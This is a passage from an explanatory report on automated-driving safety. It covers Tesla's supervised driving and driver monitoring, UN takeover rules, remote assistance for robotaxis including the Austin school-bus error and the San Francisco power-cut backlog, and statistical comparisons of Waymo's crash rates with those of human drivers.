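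These are failures of perception, but they leave the driver in the same position as a confidently wrong forecast does, because the software doesn't detect that the driver needs to take over. Tesla changed the detection system after the pedestrian's death, but an analysis of that update found that it would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA asked for more information on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and had announced no recall in this case by October.

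### Does driver monitoring work?

Driver monitoring is meant to deal with inattention. Older systems mostly detect small forces on the steering wheel, which a resting hand can produce. Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. This is a better measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone instead of the road.

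A camera can still fail to detect an inattentive driver. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, the visual monitoring will not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep while the car travelled at about 100 km/h on a Canadian motorway with two children inside. Other owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

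On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active. If his account is right, the software failed to stop for a closed road while the driver-monitoring system failed to deal with a sleeping driver.

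A driver-monitoring camera can work correctly and still alert the driver too late. If the system allowed five seconds of looking away before sounding an alert, a car at 30 m/s would travel 150 metres in that time. A shorter limit would catch more lapses but also annoy drivers who were only checking a mirror or a road sign. The camera also can't detect whether a driver facing the road has understood that the car is about to fail to stop at a red light.

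Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was asked in December 2025 whether people could text while using FSD, and he replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. Driver monitoring seems unlikely to persuade people that they must pay constant attention if the head of the company suggests otherwise.

### When nobody answers a takeover request

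At level 3, the manufacturer has to plan for a person who does not respond. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets the rules for automated lane keeping in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It covers roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where opposing traffic is physically separated. A 2022 amendment raised its speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The sequence is roughly as follows:

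1. The car issues the demand, early enough for a planned event such as a motorway exit, or as soon as it detects an unplanned one.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and makes the warning more insistent after at most 4 seconds.
3. If the driver does not take over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. A severe failure can justify starting sooner.
4. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

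A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 metres while it waits 10 seconds for the driver to take over, and another 113 metres if it then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². Its software therefore has to keep working for about 410 metres. Ten seconds is enough for an average driver in the experiments, but not for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's. If a driver needed 25 seconds, the car would already have stopped, possibly in a motorway lane.

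The car must also check that its user is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it detects no adequate sign for 30 seconds, it must warn the user, and if the user doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A user who falls asleep could therefore travel for about 55 seconds before the car starts to stop. At level 3 the car is supposed to drive safely during that time, but the same delay would be alarming at level 2.

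During a transition demand, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the person is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking. This check isn't required if the person clearly overrides the system by steering or braking. It helps distinguish touching the controls from being ready to drive, though gaze is only a rough indication of understanding.

Like SAE's definition of level 3, the regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding a sudden collision, even by braking hard. So when a level 3 system makes a wrong forecast, safety depends on its software and on the limits on which roads it can be used on, and the user can't compensate if either is inadequate. Consumers in the United States have had little opportunity to try level 3. In 2026 Land Line named Mercedes' Drive Pilot as the only such system available to them, and only on certain roads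 in California and Nevada.

### Do supervised systems still prevent crashes?

A supervised system could still be safer than a person driving alone. People driving alone also look away, and software that brakes during a lapse can prevent a crash that the driver would have caused. The driver can also correct some of the software's errors. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. Successful interventions seldom appear in official crash records, so the investigations undercount them.

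IIHS has found that cars with simpler assistance, in the form of forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as similar cars without it. This supports the idea that software can compensate for human lapses. But the people in those cars are still driving, so they don't have to supervise an automated system for long periods, and their hands are usually already on the wheel.

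There is much weaker evidence that adding continuous steering and speed control brings a further benefit. In 2024, IIHS reported little sign of such a benefit in its studies of partial automation. Tesla publishes figures showing more miles between crashes with its driver assistance engaged than without it. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so mainly on easier roads. Comparing Teslas with the average US vehicle is also misleading, because Teslas tend to be newer and have emergency braking.

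The fact that a system was engaged does not prove that it caused a crash. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports a case in which the driver had overridden the software. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes from federal filings that list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged, but the public versions of those filings are redacted.

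A fairer comparison would measure crashes per mile with and without supervised automation, using the same car models on the same roads, with emergency braking in every car. It would also have to include crashes shortly after a driver takes over, since the software can create a danger that the driver responds to too late to avoid a collision. Tesla probably holds most of the necessary data. Nearly all of the 55 documents that Land Line found in NHTSA's public file on the poor-visibility investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

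## Can a remote operator make up for the software's mistakes?

A remote operator can often help a driverless car that has stopped because its software can't determine what to do. Operators can do little about mistakes the software doesn't flag, because they usually get involved only when the car sends a request for help. Even then, their answer can be wrong, as it was beside a school bus in Austin in January 2026, or come too late, as it did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

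### How a car asks for help

Seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The most detailed letter is Waymo's, and a request from one of its cars goes roughly like this:

1. The software meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle or a dark traffic light, and sends a question. It may do this even if it could confidently carry on alone.
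2. The question goes to a free assistant who is certified for that kind of request.
3. The assistant reviews the scene and answers the question or suggests a path around the obstacle.
4. The software checks the advice against what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one case a Waymo put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
5. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from another car.

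The information a remote assistant receives varies by company. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, along with the car's planned actions. Motional's cars send a proposed plan and the view from their exterior cameras and sensors, and the assistant can approve the plan or suggest another.

According to Waymo's letter, the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds". The software keeps control while it waits, and usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo adds that these requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions. A car at 14 m/s covers 70 metres in five seconds, so no assistant could have answered in time to help with the oncoming car that turned across the ego vehicle's lane.

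The companies also say their vehicles stay safe if nobody replies. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora lorry would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

After a collision, a Waymo car alerts staff within about 100 milliseconds but is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Waymo's letter doesn't explain how the software would make sure nobody is under the car before pulling over.

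### Advice or remote driving

Tesla's staff can do something that Waymo's can't, which is to drive the car themselves. The table uses both companies' letters.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for help | The software | The software or a passenger |
| Usual help | Answers and suggested paths | Advice, a new path or destination, short low-speed nudges, system reboots |
| Can a person drive the car? | No | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
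| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |

A remote Tesla operator can take direct control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the software grants access, though Tesla's letter also says that the car has to be stationary. Direct control is meant to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to this. It lets a specially trained employee prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

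Delay affects remote driving more than remote advice, because the operator reacts to an old picture and the command then takes time to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the companies' figures for one-way delay. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
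| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's staff cite a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The staff acknowledge that no research has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

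Tesla's speed cap reduces the danger considerably. If its link had the same total delay as Motional's, 380 milliseconds, the car would travel an extra 1.7 metres before responding at 10 mph (4.5 m/s), compared with 11.4 metres at 30 m/s. If the operator took one second to react and the car braked at 6 m/s², it would need about 7.8 metres to stop from 10 mph, including the delay. That is acceptable on an empty road but not with a pedestrian 5 metres ahead. A low speed also doesn't help an operator who can't see a person lying against the car, and driverless taxis from Cruise and Zoox have moved, or started to move, with someone in that position.

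Transmission delay matters much less when a remote operator gives the vehicle advice than when they drive it. If an answer takes five seconds, using overseas staff adds about 0.2 seconds, or 4%. The larger risk is that the scene changes while the operator is reading the question.

### What the job asks of an assistant

A driver supervising a level 2 car has to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens. A remote assistant gets a series of short tasks, which should make it easier to stay alert, but has not seen how each scene developed. A driver who has followed a bus for a minute knows it has just stopped for children, while the assistant has to work this out from the images on screen.

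Waymo measures its assistants by how often they are correct and how long they take. Accuracy and speed can conflict when requests pile up. Assistants who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and have to retrain, which should discourage careless answers but could also make people slower when speed matters most. Waymo has published no data on either effect.

Shifts and breaks vary widely between companies. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with lunch and other breaks. Fatigue probably matters less for a remote assistant, who only gives advice, than for a remote driver, but a tired assistant can still give the wrong advice.

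### Seventy people on duty

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes about 70 Waymo agents overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis. The numbers match Waymo's own, but "overseeing" is misleading because the agents don't watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) confirms that the 70 are the people on duty worldwide at any time, including the US team that handles collisions and emergency services.

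Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. That requires 294 people working 40 hours each, plus more to cover holidays and sickness.

The staffing level also limits how much help the cars can be getting. Waymo reported more than 400,000 trips and four million miles a week, or about 34 trips and 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. Even if all 70 assistants were busy every minute, they could give each trip an average of at most 1.8 minutes. They could not be driving all the cars remotely, though a few trips could still need a lot of help.

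Waymo had about 43 cars for each assistant in February. By November, according to Rivers, it had 4,488 driverless vehicles, so it would have needed about 105 assistants on duty to keep the same ratio. It may need fewer, since it says software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed:

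1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

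Nobody was hurt. The software's first response was right, and a human answer led it to do the wrong thing. (The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall was a different one, in the software's own predictions and rules.)

Markey's staff ask whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw old images because of a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation. A slow connection is also doubtful, because the bus's signals had already been on while several cars passed. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus, misread the question or been misled by the passing traffic. The NTSB has not determined the cause.

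The companies say their software would reject dangerous advice. This works best when the sensors can detect the danger independently, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the software had requested the information it needed to determine whether the car was allowed to go. As the software's uncertainty about a scene increases, it needs an assistant more and is less able to catch the assistant's mistakes.

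It could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the software is 99% sure that the signals are active, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 67%

so the car should keep waiting. If it had been only 80% sure, the same answer would bring the chance down to about 7.5%. That may still be too high to risk passing a bus that is loading children, when asking a second assistant would take a few more seconds. A second opinion helps less if both people are looking at the same unclear picture. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has published neither its assistants' error rate nor how its software combines their answers with its own estimate.

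### How a queue builds up

Remote help can also fail when too many cars request it at once. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute, well within the limit. If each requests help every ten minutes, they send 300 a minute, and the queue grows by 160 a minute.

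The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that has stopped to wait sends no new requests. If every car stops until it gets an answer, the queue levels off when the cars still driving send 140 requests a minute. At one request per ten minutes of driving, that is 1,400 cars. The other 1,600 are stopped, with an average wait of about 11 minutes (1,600 / 140). If demand then returned to one request an hour, the backlog would take about 16 minutes to clear.

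Real capacity is probably lower than 140 requests a minute because assistants take breaks, not all of them are certified for every kind of request, and some may be dealing with a collision. But the queue shrinks if the software resolves a problem while the car is waiting for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing about the outage to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply.

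Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

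Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the state's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

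Waymo's robotaxis stopped nearly 1,600 times during the December power outage, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). In its account of a March 2026 hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars. The SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

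The backlog is surprising given Waymo's other figures. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all the crossings happened between noon and 5:55 p.m., that is about 20 a minute. Even if half came in the last hour and every one led to a request, there would be about 60 requests a minute, or 110 with the ordinary requests from the earlier example. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per request should have been able to handle 140 a minute.

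So the peak was much sharper than this, the answers took longer, or only some of the assistants could handle that kind of question. Cars stuck in the jams may also have sent many other requests. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited.

Answering requests faster might not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if each assistant handles one car at a time and nobody is directing the group. Remote driving could have saved some trips to retrieve cars, but it occupies an operator for longer than answering a request does. If moving a car took three minutes, 70 people could move only about 23 cars a minute.

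Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had known about dark traffic signals for hours before it suspended the service, which supports his view. But the software also contributed, because it could cross dark junctions unaided but was designed to wait for an answer once it had asked a remote operator. A stopped car could meet the system's criteria for a safe state and still block an ambulance.

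Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole area as having a power cut, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. This replaces hundreds of separate answers with one decision, which should prevent a similar backlog. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo also planned an update to make its cars cross such junctions "more decisively". But with fewer requests, staff have fewer chances to catch a car that has misjudged a junction.

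### Mistakes that produce no request

The cars in Austin and San Francisco detected that they needed help, but a car whose software has misread the road with high confidence won't send a request. Waymo's assistants don't monitor cars to spot when one needs help, and Tesla's can't connect to a car unless the company's software assigns them to it.

The two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix probably failed in this way, because their software had a clear but wrong forecast of the pickup's movement. The freeway closures may be another example, but it isn't clear from the recall accounts whether any of those cars asked for help.

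A request for assistance is in effect an alarm from a runtime monitor, so it has the same weaknesses. If the software requested help more readily, it would catch more mistakes but also send the assistants more false alarms. Guo and Su's block monitor wrongly flagged 24% of normal motorway driving when set to catch 95% of distribution shifts. If 3,000 cars each used that monitor to check one stretch of road a minute, they would send about 720 unnecessary requests a minute, five times what the 70 assistants in the example could answer.

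Remote operators could instead watch the cars continuously, as an operator did inside Uber's test car. That would take far more staff and bring back the problem of staying alert for rare faults, with an added transmission delay. At 15 m/s, a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction means the car travels another 4.5 metres before it starts to brake.

### What the companies disclose

The companies argue that remote assistance adds a layer of safety because a person can supply context while the software does all the driving. Waymo says an audit it commissioned from the inspection company TÜV SÜD in 2025 confirmed that its programme followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. Motional says its software learns from the help it receives. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The drop suggests progress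 on obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

Markey objects mainly that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. He argues that frequent help would undermine their claims about how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair point about autonomy, but in San Francisco the number of requests determined how long cars stood in the road. More useful figures would be the share of requests in which a car can't go on without an answer, the longest waiting times and the rate of wrong answers.

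Little is publicly known about how often remote staff contribute to crashes. Markey asked each company to describe any such crash or near miss. Motional said it had had none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin error, treated its incident records as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Zoox referred to the crash reports it files with NHTSA, which would mention any part played by its remote staff. Those reports would not include an error like the one in Austin, because it caused no collision.

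Waymo has also been inconsistent about what it keeps secret. At a state hearing on 9 January 2026, it declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it published the figures voluntarily. In its letter to Markey, it refused to disclose the ratio of assistants to vehicles but gave the number of people on duty and the size of the fleet.

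### Rules for remote staff

Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistants' qualifications, response times or location. Waymo and Aurora follow a voluntary best practice from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Zoox is a partial exception, because the federal exemption for its vehicles permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

California has gone further. Zoox's letter cites a state regulation on training remote staff, and Nuro writes that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants before adding them to the company's permits. Companies that carry passengers must also report stops of two minutes or more to the Public Utilities Commission, though Waymo claims confidentiality for that data in its regular reports.

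Critics want more binding rules for remote assistance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the power cut shows the need to regulate how companies use it. On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the practice and was working on a bill. The bill would set standards for assistants' location and qualifications and for connection delay, and would require companies to report more.

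Markey particularly criticises Waymo for employing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its American staff. A US licence might help an assistant recognise a situation like the one in Austin, but the person who gave the wrong answer there worked in Michigan. Error rates for each site would show whether location matters. In San Francisco, cars were waiting for a free assistant, so a limit on connection delay would not have shortened the queue. A rule could instead limit how long a car may stand in traffic waiting for an answer, or require a company to take cars off the road when its assistants can't keep up. Zoox says it already reduces the number of available robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy.

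## How safe are driverless fleets overall, and what can their record not show?

Waymo's driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and an independent study supports this. They have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they also reduce deaths, and evidence is limited for freeway driving and for other companies' fleets. Crash rates also leave out many of the failures that led to recalls, because driving past a school bus or into a closed lane is not counted unless it results in a collision.

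### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
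| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that its fleet had 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 instead of 58. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In an earlier edition, which covered 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction and 35 fewer crashes, which also implies about 3. The percentage rose because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without adding to the count. A few crashes may still be missing, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. But even if the true count were 6, the reduction would be 90%.

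Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars counts twice, because the mileage total includes both cars.
3. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are higher in dense districts.
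4. For the any-injury comparison only, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people don't report to the police.

Without the fourth step, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked.

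Waymo's team published the method in peer-reviewed papers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, measured safety by liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re's study partly addresses this objection because it also compared Waymo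 with human-driven cars from recent model years, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for IIHS, the insurer-funded research group. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each incident to the police. By that standard, only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases as reportable.

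Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is a preprint and had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, but not for the choice of crashes or benchmark.

Two benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the one from Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. It is reassuring that Waymo's injury-crash rate comes out much lower with either benchmark, by 90% with the first and 76% with the second.

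Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since 31 of the 64 Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries in Waymo's data. The Waymos and the human drivers also drove in different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data to adjust for this.

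Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes. In the IIHS study, its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference. In Waymo's newer data, 88 of roughly 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. A car that brakes for no good reason can be hit from behind without being legally at fault, so counting only at-fault crashes could hide a planning problem. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* examines the arguments for and against counting this way.

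IIHS president David Harkey concluded in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But Off the Kuff's *Are robotaxis actually safer than human drivers?* quotes a journalist who interviewed many independent researchers and found them unconvinced.

### Tesla, Zoox and the missing mileage

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, which the federal crash database doesn't include. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

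Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between their launch in summer 2025 and January 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated that they had driven about 800,000 paid miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. It called this nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because people rarely report minor bumps. Tech Brew reports that in two of the five latest crashes, a Tesla reversed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph.

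A comparison with Waymo's own federal reports is somewhat fairer. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months. If those were the first six months of 2026, when Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles, its rate was about 8 per million miles, against 17.5 for Tesla. Because Tesla's figure is based on only 14 crashes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29. The estimate of Tesla's mileage also leaves out unpaid miles. If its cars had driven twice as far, the two rates would be almost the same. More recently, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

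Even less is known about Zoox. The IIHS sample includes 53 crashes involving its vehicles up to the end of 2024, but the researchers classed none of them as driverless. Zoox has since had the crashes that led to its 2025 recalls, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without knowing its mileage.

Waymo's record does not show how safe other companies' driverless fleets are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo during early driverless operation in San Francisco, under the same reporting rules. The samples were small, at about 1 million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise.

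Researchers can still compare the mix of crashes without mileage data, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for every company that files reports. The mix can be misleading on its own. If a fleet has 4 intersection crashes where human drivers would have 40, and 12 rear-end crashes where they would have 20, rear-end crashes make up three quarters of the fleet's total, compared with a third for human drivers, even though the fleet has fewer of them.

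### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

If a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A record of n miles without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The US death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024, and showing a lower rate than that takes 250 million miles without a death. The target has since become harder to reach because human driving has become safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which requires 273 million miles. For the first half of 2026, the agency's estimate is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which requires 294 million. (The National Safety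 Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same months.)

Even if no one had died in a crash involving Waymo's cars, its 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit of 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the 2025 rate. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Koopman warns that people sometimes say "no fatal crashes" when they mean none that were the robotaxi's fault. With one fatal crash, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with three it becomes 7.8. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three were fatal, and the upper limit is between 1.1 and 2.9 per 100 million miles.

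The national rate is also a poor comparison for a city taxi, because it covers every kind of road and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on city streets were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet beats that rate would take only 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study, human drivers at that rate would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes on average and in none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence that its rate is lower.

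The rule of three also applies only if the fleet has had no deaths, and even a much safer fleet will probably have some. A fleet whose true death rate was half the 2025 US rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. It would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer than the US average.

Differences in the rate of less severe crashes can be detected sooner because those crashes are more common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) noted that the company's 6.1 million miles of supervised driving were enough to detect fairly large differences in minor collisions but not in severe ones. A 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, especially as Waymo's software can't drive drunk or distracted, but it doesn't prove one. A car that seldom crashes, but doesn't brake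 when it is about to, could have few injury crashes and an unusually high share of deaths among them. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the companies are claiming victory before they have enough data on severe crashes.

### New software and new roads

All these calculations treat the fleet as a single driver whose skill stays the same. Waymo combines the miles from every software release, partly because each release alone has too few for a meaningful result. It points out that studies of emergency braking also combine different systems. Pooling the miles is reasonable for measuring the average benefit so far, but it provides little evidence about whether the latest release is safe.

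The software release behind Waymo's school-bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks. At four million miles a week, a fleet covers 36 million miles in that time. Even if it has no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate is 8.3 per 100 million miles, about eight times the national rate. A release that tripled the risk of death could easily be used for nine weeks and replaced without anyone noticing the increase in the death count.

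Earlier miles still provide some evidence of safety if most of the software is unchanged. If engineers gave each of 235 million older miles a quarter of the weight of a new one, the total would be equivalent to about 95 million new miles and the limit would fall to 3.2. But the right weight depends on what changed, and engineers can't determine it from the crash record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses a similar problem that insurers have when a fleet moves into new conditions.

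Miles driven on other roads may be very weak evidence of safety on a new type of road. Both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study leave out freeways, where Waymo suspended its service in November 2026. Ten million freeway miles without a death would give an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo also notes that the cities in its data have no significant snowfall, so its results don't measure how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

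### How a low average can hide repeated failures

A fleet's crash rate is an average of its rates in different situations, weighted by the miles it drives in each. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a situation in which Waymo's injury crash rate is 37.7, ten times the human average of 3.77. That situation would add only about 0.004 to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67. Waymo would still have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, even though its cars would be dangerous in that situation.

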